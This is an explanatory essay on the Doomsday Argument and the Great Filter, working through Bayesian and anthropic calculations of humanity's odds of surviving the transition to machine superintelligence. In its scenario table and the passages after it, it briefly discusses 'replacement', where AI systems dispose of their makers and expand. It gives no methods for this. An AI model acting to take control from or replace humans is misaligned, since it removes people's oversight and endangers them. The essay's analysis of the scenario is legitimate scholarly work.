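# What the Great Filter and the Doomsday Argument say about surviving the transition to machine superintelligence

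## What the two arguments claim about a dangerous transition

The Doomsday Argument and the Great Filter are arguments about how much of a future humanity, or anything that comes from it, is likely to have. Both draw a large conclusion from very little evidence. According to the Doomsday Argument, the number of people who have lived so far implies that fewer people are probably still to come than other evidence suggests. According to the Great Filter argument, astronomers see only dead matter in the sky because some step between dead matter and visible expansion through space almost never succeeds. Humanity may have already passed that step or may still face it.

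The transition is the period in which a civilisation builds machine intelligence that far exceeds its own. The ordinary way to estimate the civilisation's chances of surviving it is to study the machines, the people who build them and the rules those people work under. The two arguments are based instead on the civilisation's place in history and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. Neither argument has a premise about computers. If they work, they raise the probability of a whole class of futures, and anyone who wants a figure for the transition must still decide how much of that class it accounts for.

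### The Doomsday Argument

By the start of this century about 60 billion humans had lived, and roughly one in ten of them was still alive. If humanity dies out soon, people alive now have a fairly ordinary birth rank (their position in the order of all human births), but if humanity lasts, their rank is extremely early. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, estimates that only one human in 10,000 would then have lived when we do, or fewer than one in ten million if humanity settles the galaxy. According to the Doomsday Argument, we should be reluctant to believe we are such rare exceptions when an early end would make our position unremarkable, so we should consider an early end more probable than we did before.

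The astrophysicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the Doomsday Argument, in the early 1980s, but he published almost nothing on it. The printed version of his lecture from that period, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), is about the rarity of intelligent life and does not contain the argument. The closest it comes is Carter's reply to a questioner that a man-made ecological disaster "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle", his name for the rule that observers must allow for the conditions of their own existence when they interpret what they see. The philosopher John Leslie put the argument into print in May 1989, in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society. Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists this as the first exposition. Leslie had to work "only from rumours about how Carter was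 running it". *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* (McCutcheon, 2018) quotes that phrase and argues that the version now standard is cruder than Carter's own principles would support. Carter later stated the conclusion himself in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2004), where he calls it a "rather obvious conclusion" that our civilisation is unlikely to contain a much larger number of people in the future.

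The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar view independently and published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993). He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so it had an even chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, and Gott recalls in a magazine article that this success led him to write up the logic. His method uses only how long a thing has already lasted, whereas Leslie starts from an ordinary estimate of the dangers and then adjusts it, raising his own estimate of the chance of extinction within five centuries from about 5 per cent to 40.

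In the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (2002) reports that most people who hear the argument think something must be wrong with it, while a small minority find it obviously right. Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but that most attempts to refute it also fail.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson first posted *The Great Filter* online in 1996 and last revised it in September 1998. The essay starts from the expectation that life spreads into whatever niche it can reach. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space would expand even if only a few of its members wanted to go. After a million years, their descendants would have taken over most of the usable matter within reach. They would leave marks, such as collectors around stars or dismantled planets. Yet Jupiter has not been dismantled, and physicists can explain the stars and galaxies well without supposing that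 anyone has altered them. Among about a billion trillion stars, none seems to have given rise to such an expansion in time for us to see it.

Hanson lays out a path of nine stages: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and a "colonization explosion". Somewhere along that path the odds must be terrible. The Great Filter is his name for whatever makes them so. In symbols that are not Hanson's,

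P(visible expansion) = P(reaching our stage) × P(visible expansion, once at our stage)

and the empty sky shows only that the product on the right is tiny. A small first factor means a large past filter, which humanity has already got through. A small second factor means a large late filter, with the transition among the candidates for it. Because the two trade off against each other, good news about the origin of life is bad news about the future. Hanson draws the consequence that signals from extraterrestrials would be a bad sign, and a worse one the closer they came from.

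Hanson says his concern "has a different basis than the simple statistical arguments" of Gott and Leslie. He argues that their results depend heavily on other assumptions, while the conclusion that the filter is very large hardly does. This is a fair point about the size of the whole filter, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the transition is. How much of the filter remains ahead depends on how hard it was for life to begin, for cells to become complex and for brains to grow, and Hanson says "there is ample room for disagreement" on those questions. He guesses that most of the filter lies in the biological past.

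### Bayes' rule and the two urns

Both arguments use the same rule for changing one's mind. It is easiest to handle in odds, where the odds of theory A against theory B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Carter writes Bayes' rule in this form:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last bracket is the prior odds, the odds assigned before seeing the evidence E. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable E is under each theory. Their product is the posterior odds.

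Leslie presented the Doomsday Argument with balls in urns, and Bostrom gives a clean version. One of two identical urns holds ten balls and the other holds a million, with the balls in each numbered from 1 up. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball from it at random, and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the likelihood ratio is 100,000. Since the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are 100,000 to 1 that the ball came from the small urn, a probability of about 99.999 per cent.

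If the urn were chosen not by a fair coin but by a device that picks the small urn once for every million times it picks the large one, drawing ball number 7 would still multiply the odds of the small urn by 100,000. Those odds would then be only 1 in favour for every 10 against, a probability of about 9 per cent. In the human case, the number on the ball is one's birth rank and the size of the urn is the number of humans who will ever live. Leslie insisted that the argument yields a shift in probability, and that somebody who starts out very confident in a long human future may still be fairly confident afterwards.

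The Great Filter argument applies Bayes' rule differently from the Doomsday Argument. Suppose there are three hypotheses, with invented prior probabilities. The first, at 80 per cent, is that life easily reaches our stage and easily expands from there. The second, at 10 per cent, is that reaching our stage is hard but expanding afterwards is easy. The third, also at 10 per cent, is that reaching our stage is easy but a large late filter makes expansion hard. An empty sky is almost impossible on the first hypothesis and about equally likely on the other two. Ruling out the first therefore raises the other two to 50 per cent each. The probability of a large late filter has risen fivefold, but the evidence does not favour the third hypothesis over the second, so their relative probability is still whatever biology or other evidence had already suggested.

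That sum does not account for humanity's existence. Civilisations like ours are common on the third hypothesis and very rare on the second, so our existence might count in favour of the third. Carter gives the example of a farmer who sets a trap to find out whether mice or rats are taking his wheat, and catches a mouse. The catch is not evidence against rats, because the trap was a mousetrap and would not have caught a rat. Similarly, the first planet that any observers examine must have life on it, so the presence of life on Earth cannot show that life is common. Carter's treatment therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Other people do treat our existence as evidence, and the disagreement is over which of two assumptions to make.

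### Sampling assumptions and the reference class

The Doomsday Argument treats a person's birth rank like the ball drawn from the urn, and it needs a reason to do so because nobody drew the birth rank. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom formulated, provides one. It states that a person should reason as if they were a random member of a set of observers who actually exist, called their reference class.

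The boundaries of the reference class are disputed. Carter wants it to include extraterrestrials with intellectual abilities comparable to ours. Olum (2000) points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that on some set-ups the answer can depend on whether one could have been a chimpanzee, which is odd because we already know that we are not chimpanzees.

Under the rival self-indication assumption (SIA), a person should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in their situation exist. If two theories are otherwise equally good but one has a thousand times as many such observers, SIA favours that theory by a thousand to one before any further evidence is considered. SSA alone does not favour a theory for having more observers.

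### Four ways the transition can end

"Doom" is too imprecise a word for what the two arguments predict, because the transition to superintelligence could be disastrous for a civilisation without leaving the universe empty. Four outcomes therefore need separate names.

Extinction without successors means that humanity ends and nothing it made goes on to expand. Replacement means that humanity ends or loses control while its machines continue and spread. Leslie was already worried about replacement in 1996, when he noted that several people in artificial intelligence thought it might be good if computers replaced all humans. He doubted that such computers would be conscious, however smart they were. Confined survival means that humanity lives on but never expands visibly, because it cannot or chooses not to. Human-led expansion means that humanity or its chosen descendants survive and spread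 through space.

The Doomsday Argument is about the number of observers, while the Great Filter is about visible expansion. In the table, an outcome is "doom" for an argument if the argument makes that kind of future more probable.

| Outcome of the transition | Doomsday Argument | Great Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | Doom | Doom |
| Replacement | Doom if the machines are outside the reference class; not doom if they are inside it and numerous | Not doom |
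| Confined survival | Doom if few people are still to come; not doom if a large population lasts a long time | Doom |
| Human-led expansion | Not doom, so long as it brings vast numbers of people | Not doom |

Only the first row has the same clear verdict in both columns, and even that verdict needs a qualification. If machines outlived humanity but stayed where they were, the sky would look just as empty. But if those machines were numerous and counted as observers, the outcome would no longer be doom under the Doomsday Argument.

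Both arguments allow humanity to survive for a long time without spreading beyond Earth, so the "doom" they predict can be mild. Carter allows that a slow decline in numbers, perhaps a deliberate one, would satisfy the Doomsday Argument as well as a catastrophe would. Bostrom adds that the argument is compatible with humanity surviving for millions of years if the population falls drastically or people live very much longer. For the Great Filter, Hanson considers the possibility that travel between the stars is too hard, which would leave humanity likely to survive but unlikely to reach other stars. He also counts deliberately giving up colonization as a failure. When he spreads the filter over a list of steps, he gives the final one, "not destroying ourselves soon (or permanently banning colonization)", a chance of about one per cent. By that definition, humanity would fail the final step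 if a superintelligence kept it safe and comfortable on one planet for a billion years.

The replacement row matters most for the transition, because many people who worry about superintelligence have in mind a machine that disposes of its makers and then pursues its own aims. What the Doomsday Argument implies about this outcome depends on whether such machines are observers of the relevant kind. The Great Filter argument does count them, since Hanson's colonists include "space-traveling machine intelligences". A shell of solar collectors would look the same to an astronomer whether or not its builders' ancestors approved of them or were still alive. If some earlier civilisation had lost control to expanding machines, near enough and long enough ago, the results ought to be visible from Earth. The empty sky is therefore no evidence that the transition tends to end in replacement, and if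 anything it is evidence against such endings being common.

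## Calculating the Doomsday shift from birth rank or elapsed time

The doomsday shift is how much the Doomsday Argument changes a starting estimate of humanity's prospects. Carter and Leslie's version of the argument gives a formula for it.

### The Carter–Leslie calculation

Let N be the number of humans who will ever live and r a person's birth rank. Under the self-sampling assumption, with all humans as the reference class, the person reasons as if they had an equal chance of being any of the N. The probability of their rank is therefore

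P(rank r | total N) = 1/N if N is at least r, and 0 if N is less than r

The zero covers totals that the person's own existence rules out. For larger totals r does not appear on the right-hand side, so it plays no further part in comparing them. If N₁ and N₂ are both at least r, Bayes' rule gives

odds of N₁ against N₂, given r = prior odds × (N₂ / N₁)

If a theory predicts ten times as many people as its rival, its odds relative to that rival therefore fall by a factor of ten. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom applies this to totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people. Someone's confidence in the smaller total would rise from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

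Bostrom (1996) argues in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* that a person's birth rank changes the odds between two theories of how many people there will ever be because the rank is more probable on one theory than on the other. He is replying to the objection that having a particular rank proves nothing, since any rank is improbable however many people there will be. He agrees that improbability alone doesn't change the odds.

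Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) derive the same factor differently in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They describe an imaginary reasoner, Alice, by everything she remembers, including her birth rank. If enough humans live for somebody to have that rank, Alice could occur at exactly one place in the birth order, and she does so with some tiny probability ε. Given that she exists, the probability that she is the one reasoning, out of all N humans, is 1/N. The product is ε/N, and ε cancels when Alice compares two possible values of N.

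Estimates of the birth rank of people alive today depend on how broadly one defines "human" in prehistory. Brewer and colleagues use about 50 billion and Bostrom uses 60 billion, while the example here assumes 117 billion. The example also assumes that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of failing the transition to machine superintelligence, that failure would bring the total number of humans ever born to 125 billion, and that success would bring it to 125 trillion. Failure would therefore leave 8 billion more births, or about 60 years' worth at 130 million a year.

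The prior odds of failure are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 125 trillion divided by 125 billion, which is 1,000. The posterior odds are therefore 1,000 to 9, and the probability of failure rises from 10 per cent to about 99.1 per cent.

That result depends as much on how many people would ever live if the transition succeeds as on how dangerous the transition is. The table gives the probability of failure after the shift, assuming in every case that 125 billion people ever live if the transition fails.

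| Starting chance of failure | Success brings 1.25 trillion people | Success brings 125 trillion | Success brings 125 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 91.0% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 99.1% | 99.999% |

By this reasoning, someone who learns that the galaxy could hold a thousand times more people than they had thought must multiply the odds of failure by a thousand, even though they have learned nothing about machines or the people who build them. Many readers will take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. Even if it is sound, the size of the shift depends on how large a future one assumes.

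### A spread of possible totals

A realistic estimate needs more than two totals. Humanity could come through the transition and die out a few centuries later, or survive for a very long time with few births. Suppose the probability of failure stays at 10 per cent and the other 90 per cent is split evenly among four futures of different sizes.

| Total number of humans | Before the shift | After the shift |
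|---|---|---|
| 125 billion (failure) | 10% | 42.1% |
| 250 billion | 22.5% | 47.4% |
| 1.25 trillion | 22.5% | 9.5% |
| 12.5 trillion | 22.5% | 0.9% |
| 125 trillion | 22.5% | 0.1% |

The probability of failure now rises to 42 per cent instead of 99. The most probable outcome is that humanity survives the transition but then has only about as many more births as it has had so far.

This is because the shift depends on the average of 1/N, which small totals dominate. The four successful futures average nearly 35 trillion people, but the two-total formula gives the right answer only with their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of 1/N), which is about 820 billion. The likelihood ratio then drops from 1,000 to about 6.5. Leslie's adjustment, from 5 per cent to 40, multiplies the odds by about 13, so it belongs with these milder cases.

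The fall in the probability of large futures is much less sensitive to such choices. In the table, the probability that more than a trillion humans will ever be born falls from 67.5 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. How the lost probability is redistributed depends on which small futures one thought possible at the start, and a failed transition to machine superintelligence is only one of them.

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, two critics of the Doomsday Argument, tried to defeat it by giving equal probability to every total number of humans, in steps of a billion, up to some maximum. They pointed out that anyone can make the expected number of humans as large as they like by raising the maximum. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of his 2002 book, that everyone, whether or not they accept the argument, should base the starting probabilities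 on the evidence about pandemics, wars and other dangers rather than choose them freely. If Korb and Oliver's trick worked, Bostrom says, people could also have used it to stop worrying during the Cuban missile crisis.

The shift is also considerable with Korb and Oliver's own numbers. With a maximum of 2,048 billion people and a birth rank of 60 billion, the expected total falls to 562 billion. Bostrom reports this as a 43 per cent drop from 994 billion, but that figure leaves out the 60 billion people already born. Including them makes the expected total before the shift about 1,054 billion, so the drop is about 47 per cent.

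### Gott's rule

Gott's method dispenses with a list of hypotheses. Suppose that something has lasted for a time t and that the moment of observation falls at random within its whole lifetime. Then the fraction of the lifetime already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The future is at least Y times as long as the past exactly when that fraction is 1/(1 + Y) or less, so

P(future is at least Y × past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

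A 95 per cent interval excludes the first and last fortieth of the lifetime. If the observation comes just after the first fortieth, 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If it comes just before the last fortieth, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years and calculates with 95 per cent confidence that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott notes that this is close to what one would expect for a random mammal species, whose average lifetime is 2 million years, although the calculation uses no data on other mammals.

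Counting births instead of years gives a much earlier lower limit. With a birth rank of 60 billion, Bostrom gets between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future births. A rank of 117 billion gives limits of 3 billion and about 4.6 trillion. Gott supposes that if humans settled the galaxy, at least a billion times as many people would live in the future as have lived so far. Under the rule, the chance of that is about one in a billion.

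Gott has tested the rule on stage shows and political leaders' terms, which end soon enough to check. On 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within the predicted limits. He also looked at the 313 heads of state and government in power on that date. He counted 312 of their terms as settled, and 295 of those (94.55 per cent) ended within the limits.

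These results are close to what Gott predicted, but the test is easy to pass. The upper limit is 1,521 times the lower limit, and a random date will usually fall in the middle 95 per cent of whatever is going on at the time. It is much harder to show that the rule works well for one particular thing whose age and nature we know. Bill Clinton, for example, had been president for 127 days, so the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the constitution's term limits and the record of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 more days, and Clinton left after 2,795. Gott accepts that such records can give tighter predictions, but he argues for applying the rule to humanity because nobody has such records for intelligent species.

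### Caves's criticism and the missing prior

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that the rule confuses two questions. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, imagines a large collection of things of one kind that started at random times and are still going. Half of them must be in the first half of their lives, whatever their usual lifespan. This is Gott's rule, and it is true but trivial, because it applies to an item whose age we do not know. Once we learn the age, we have to compare the item with others of the same age. The chance of lasting at least Y times as long again is then

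P(future is at least Y × past | age t) = S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)

where S(t) is the probability that a thing of this kind lasts at least as long as t. All the information about the future is in S, which Gott's argument does nothing to supply.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department in 1999 and picked the six that were over ten. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott 1,000 dollars per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. If Gott had believed the rule for each dog, he could have expected to gain 3,000 dollars by accepting all six bets. Physics World reported that Gott answered, "I don't do bets." By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves says he would have won every bet.

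Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his 95 per cent limits would hold for at least 22 of all 24 dogs. He is probably right, but in saying so he concedes Caves's main point. The rule works for a group chosen without regard to age, but Gott wants to apply it to a single species whose age he has put into the formula.

Adding a prior turns the rule into a genuine prediction. Gott borrows an example from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has. Jeffreys starts with a prior proportional to 1/n, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of sizes. Multiplying this prior by 1/n, the chance of seeing that particular tram, gives 1/n². The probability that the town has at least n trams is then 100/n, which agrees exactly with Gott's rule.

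Caves objects that the same steps fail for durations. A visitor who arrives in Berlin on a random date is more likely to find a wall standing if the wall lasts for a century than if it lasts for a decade. The chance of finding it is proportional to its total duration T, so finding it is evidence for a long life. This factor of T cancels the factor of 1/T, and the visitor learns only that the wall has not fallen yet. To get Gott's rule back, Caves has to start with a prior proportional to 1/T². That prior has no characteristic timescale, and he allows that the rule is the best available when nobody can identify one, but people can identify one for dogs, governments and most human institutions.

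In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom observes that Gott's method requires the observation to fall within the lifetime of the thing observed, however long that lifetime turns out to be. This is usually false for walls, since a visitor can arrive in Berlin before anyone builds the wall. But no human can exist outside human history, and SSA amounts to assuming that the requirement holds for humans. A supporter of the self-indication assumption would restore Caves's cancelling factor by counting a person's existence as evidence for a larger total.

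*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin 2018) writes out Gott's argument for birth rank. The prior for the total number of people, N, is k/N, where k is a constant, and SSA gives a likelihood of 1/N. For a birth rank r, the probability that the total exceeds x is then r/x, so with 95 per cent confidence the total is at most 20 times the rank. For a rank of 117 billion, that is 2.34 trillion people. The chance of reaching the running example's 125 trillion is about 0.09 per cent. Gott's rule is therefore a Carter–Leslie calculation with one particular prior, which is a poor choice for this purpose because it includes no estimate of any danger.

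### Years, births and causes

The choice between counting years and counting births makes a large difference for a near date. Suppose humanity ends within 30 years, during which there would be roughly 4 billion more births. Gott's rule gives this a probability of 30 / (200,000 + 30), or about 0.015 per cent, if we count years. If we count births, it gives 4 / (117 + 4), or about 3.3 per cent, which is about 220 times as high.

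The gap arises because humans have not been born at a steady rate. The 117 billion births over 200,000 years average fewer than 600,000 a year, compared with about 130 million a year now. Another thirty years would therefore add very little to the age of the species but noticeably more to the number of people ever born. The lower limit of the 95 per cent interval is 5,100 years when calculated from elapsed time, but 3 billion births, or about 23 years at the present rate, when calculated from birth rank.

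Birth rank fits SSA better than elapsed time does, because SSA treats a person as a random observer rather than a visitor to a random year. Converting the result into a date requires a forecast of births. Bostrom uses a rank of 60 billion and supposes that the population settles at 12 billion and people live for about 80 years. The rule then gives a 75 per cent chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years. With a rank of 117 billion, the same chance applies to a period of about 2,300 years.

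The 3.3 per cent figure comes from a prior that would have been the same if nobody had ever built a computer or a nuclear weapon, so it should not be taken as an estimate of the danger from the transition. Someone who has studied the dangers should apply the Carter–Leslie ratio to their own estimate instead.

That ratio barely changes the relative probability of different end dates within the next century. If humanity ends after 4 billion more births, the total is 121 billion. If it ends in a hundred years, after 13 billion more births, the total is 130 billion. The likelihood ratio is 130/121, or about 1.07, so a person who thought the later date twice as probable should still think it nearly twice as probable. The shift moves probability from enormous futures to all the small ones.

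The Doomsday shift also does not change how likely one cause of doom is relative to another. In the next table, three futures share 10 per cent of the probability, and each ends after a total of 125 billion people have been born. The other 90 per cent goes to a success with 125 trillion people.

| Future | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Machines end humanity during the transition | 6% | 59.5% |
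| An engineered pandemic ends humanity first | 3% | 29.7% |
| The transition goes well, people live very long lives and births nearly stop | 1% | 9.9% |
| The transition goes well and 125 trillion people live | 90% | 0.9% |

The machines' share rises roughly tenfold, but so do the shares of the pandemic and of a future that many people would be glad to live in. The odds among the first three rows remain 6 to 3 to 1.

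### Objections to treating birth rank as a random draw

All these figures rest on the likelihood 1/N, and the most natural objection is that nobody selected us at random. Defenders accept this, but reply that SSA is a rule about how confident to be. Bostrom says it involves no actual random selection. Brewer and colleagues compare it to a game show with a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant can reasonably give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone chose the prize's door at random.

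The game show answers the complaint about a physical lottery, but the contestant doesn't know where the prize is, whereas we know roughly where we are in history. Bostrom's 1996 essay addresses this difference with a thought experiment that Leslie also discusses. A person in an isolation chamber has forgotten their birth rank and thinks it equally probable that few or many humans will ever live. If they learned that their rank was too high for the smaller total, they would be certain of the larger one. Since that discovery would raise the probability of the larger total, discovering a low rank must raise the probability of the smaller one. Bostrom argues that the rest of us should reach the same conclusion, since we have always known our rank but had not yet thought through what it implied.

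This argument is strong for the person in the chamber, but it is less clear that it applies to someone who has never been in one. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom looks for a realistic situation in which people would not know their rank. His best candidate is a universe with a million intelligent species, where nobody knows their position among all observers. But people would still know their position within their own species, so they could refuse to treat every position within it as equally likely. Bostrom leaves this objection unresolved, and a sceptic may still rely on it. SSA is coherent, but nobody has yet shown that declining to use it is a mistake.

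People also object that the Doomsday Argument samples from a population that is not yet complete. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* (2026), a forum post, makes this objection in terms of causality. It accepts that one may think of oneself as typical of everyone who has lived so far, but argues that a random draw from everyone who will ever live is not well defined until humanity is extinct, and that drawing earlier would require knowledge of the future.

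One commenter replies with an imaginary town where half the shops never close and the other half open from nine to five. Each shop gives its customers numbered tickets, starting again from 1 when it reopens. Someone who walks into a shop at random and gets ticket 20 should suspect that it closes at five, because a shop that never closes would usually have reached a much higher number. The ticket is evidence even though the later customers have not arrived yet, so the Doomsday Argument cannot be wrong merely because some people lie in the future. The post's author answers that we know a lot about shops and have no record of how intelligent species fare. That is a reason to distrust anyone's prior, but it does not show that the likelihood is wrong. The example is a weaker reply to the original complaint about random draws, since its customer did walk into a shop at random.

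The objection is harder to answer if the future is undetermined rather than just unknown. Bostrom reports that even Leslie considers the argument seriously weakened if the world is indeterministic. Bostrom disagrees, but a simple case shows why Leslie might worry. Suppose that a device with a known 10 per cent chance of firing will decide next year whether the transition fails, with the same totals as in the running example. Ordinarily, people should match their confidence to a known chance, so they should be 10 per cent confident of failure. Under SSA, they should be 99.1 per cent confident that the device will fire, although they have inspected it and found nothing unusual. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), defends a version of the matching principle that removes the shift.

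A defender of SSA can answer that the principle has exceptions. Somebody with a reliable report from the future should not go by the chances, and perhaps a low birth rank is information of that kind. This answer is consistent, but it implies that everyone alive has such a report about any event that will decide how many people follow them. Rejecting the shift also has consequences. If people should be 10 per cent confident of failure both before and after they consider their rank, the rank must be equally probable whether humanity fails or succeeds, so they have to give up the likelihood 1/N. Otherwise they have to say that 10 per cent was the wrong figure before they considered their rank, which is how the self-indication assumption cancels the shift. Nobody knows the chance of failure in the real transition, but that gives someone who rejects the shift for the device no reason to accept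 it for the transition. If low ranks are no more probable on failure than on success, they are not evidence that the transition is dangerous.

Korb and Oliver criticize the method's accuracy. They imagine a population of 1,000 in which every member infers that the total is at most twice their own rank. Of these inferences, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which they consider hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom points out that they chose the boldest claim for which the method offers even odds, so we should expect a nearly even split. If each person instead claims that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 are right, and at thirty times, 967 are right.

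Korb and Oliver also apply the reasoning to the minutes of a single life. They say that a reader who has known about the Doomsday Argument for one minute should expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom replies that the prior chance of dying in the next half-hour is so small that even a large shift would leave it small. Besides, we know how long other people live, and this knowledge cancels the shift.

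An early human who used the argument would have been badly wrong about the future. Brewer and colleagues answer that any sound statistical method will mislead the few people who get unusual data. If each of the 117 billion people in the example had claimed that the total would be at most 20 times their own rank, only about the first 5.85 billion, or 5 per cent, would already have been proved wrong. Whatever the final total, simple arithmetic guarantees that the claim will be true for about 95 per cent of all humans. It does not follow that a person who knows their rank should be 95 per cent confident of it. If humanity goes on to number 125 trillion, the claim is false for everyone alive today. As with Caves's dogs, a success rate for the whole group need not apply to a member whose position we know. Inferring one person's confidence from the group's success rate requires a prior and a reason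 to accept 1/N.

Benétreau-Dupin argues that Gott appears to learn something about the future from complete ignorance because that ignorance is represented by a single prior probability distribution. Benétreau-Dupin proposes using a set of priors, some of which fall very slowly as the total number of humans increases, and accepting only the conclusions they all support. According to Benétreau-Dupin, these priors do not agree on any upper limit to that total.

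The paper's set of priors, proportional to 1/N^γ with γ greater than 1, does not produce that result. After the update, the 95 per cent limit is r × 20^(1/γ), which approaches Gott's limit of 20r as γ approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The conclusion does hold for a wider set of priors. For example, if the prior is flat up to a maximum of 125 trillion and zero above it, a rank of 117 billion gives a 95 per cent limit of about 88 trillion. This limit grows without bound as the maximum increases.

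So a person who is truly ignorant about humanity's future can refuse Gott's prediction. Ignorance gives much less protection against Carter and Leslie's argument, because its ratio of N₂ to N₁ applies to every prior in the set. If someone says only that the chance of failing the transition is between 1 and 50 per cent, the totals in the running example shift that range to between 91 and 99.9 per cent.

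## Deciding who counts as an observer, including AI minds

The Doomsday Argument favours a small total number of members in the reference class, but a class can stop gaining members without a catastrophe. If the class is *Homo sapiens*, it ends if humans go extinct, but also if they alter themselves so much that their descendants belong to another species, or if they hand the future over to computers, the "mind children" that Bostrom mentions in his 1996 essay. If the class contains only people who have thought about the Doomsday Argument, it ends when people lose interest in the argument, and Bostrom points out that this might then be the right outcome to predict. We therefore have to choose a class before we can know which outcome the argument supports.

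### Candidates for the reference class

According to Bostrom, Leslie thinks the choice of who counts as an observer is partly up to us. Someone who wants to know how many balls in an urn are red has to decide whether pink and purple balls count as red, but any decision will do if they stick to it. Similarly, someone who wants to know how many blue-eyed humans there will ever be should do the calculation for blue-eyed humans.

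Bostrom accepts this as part of an answer, but he argues that some classes are unusable. If the class included oaks as well as humans, a person's rank in it would be evidence about how many oaks will grow in the future. That is absurd, because nobody could have been an oak. A class can also be too narrow. Anyone who compares themselves only with people born on the same day or later will come very early in that class if humanity lasts at all.

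Leslie, following a suggestion from Carter, accepts even this narrow class. He thinks it does no harm because the prior probability that humanity will end in any particular week is tiny. Bostrom replies that this prior is the same whichever class one chooses, so it cannot compensate for shifts of many different sizes. The running example supports him. About 2.5 million people are born in a week and 13 billion in a century. If the class includes all humans, the shift favours an end this week over an end in a hundred years by a factor of about 1.1. If a baby born today counts only people born today or later, the factor is 5,200.

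Several classes satisfy these restrictions. The running example uses the class of all humans, which has the advantage that people have at least a rough idea of their rank in it, but its boundaries are vague. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, asks whether the other great apes belong and says that such changes could easily alter the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. He also imagines that our descendants settle the galaxy only after they have put computers in their brains. If the computers disqualify them from the class, the Doomsday Argument gives no reason to doubt that they will settle it.

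Including all observers in the class avoids drawing a line around one species, and *The Doomsday Argument* derives the shift from this universal class. But the class then includes any extraterrestrials, who can cancel the shift. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines that we know of a million species with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. A random observer is a thousand times as likely to belong to a large species as to a small one, but a random member of a large species has only a one in a thousand chance of being among its first 200 billion. The two factors cancel, so our low rank is no evidence about which kind of species we are. If we knew that extraterrestrials existed but not how many species stayed small, our rank would be evidence that small species are common. Bostrom concludes that the calculation must include everyone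 in the class, but Leslie rejects this requirement.

One can also count observer-moments (short stretches of experience) instead of whole lives. Bostrom favours this in his 1996 essay because it settles how to weigh a long life against a short one, or a waking hour against a sleeping one. It leaves open whether an intense moment should count for more than a drowsy one.

The narrowest serious candidate for the reference class is people who know the Doomsday Argument. Under Leslie's colour analogy, anyone who wants to know how many such people there will be can use this class. Bostrom lists it beside wider classes, such as everyone who could understand the argument or everyone who is conscious, but he later calls it arguably implausible. Carter thought of the argument a little over forty years ago, so by Gott's rule there is an even chance that people will stop thinking about it within roughly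 the next forty years, which humanity could easily survive.

### How the choice changes the forecast for the transition

Suppose the running example's 10 per cent chance of failure is split evenly between extinction without successors and replacement, leaving 90 per cent for human-led expansion. As before, the total is 125 billion under extinction and 125 trillion under human-led expansion. Under replacement, it is also 125 trillion if machines count as well as humans.

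| Outcome | Before the shift | AI minds count | AI minds do not count | Only biological humans count, and none of the expanding descendants are biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 5% | 98.1% | 49.6% | 5% |
| Replacement | 5% | 0.1% | 49.6% | 5% |
| Human-led expansion | 90% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 90% |

If AI minds count as observers, replacement and human-led expansion both lose a factor of 1,000 relative to extinction, so the odds between them stay at 1:18. A person who fears that machines will take over and fill the galaxy should then fear that outcome less and fear much more that nothing will fill it. If AI minds do not count, replacement leaves the class of observers as small as extinction does, and its odds against human-led expansion rise from 1:18 to about 56:1. The last column follows Neal's suggestion about altered descendants, under which the class has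 125 billion members whatever happens, so the odds do not shift.

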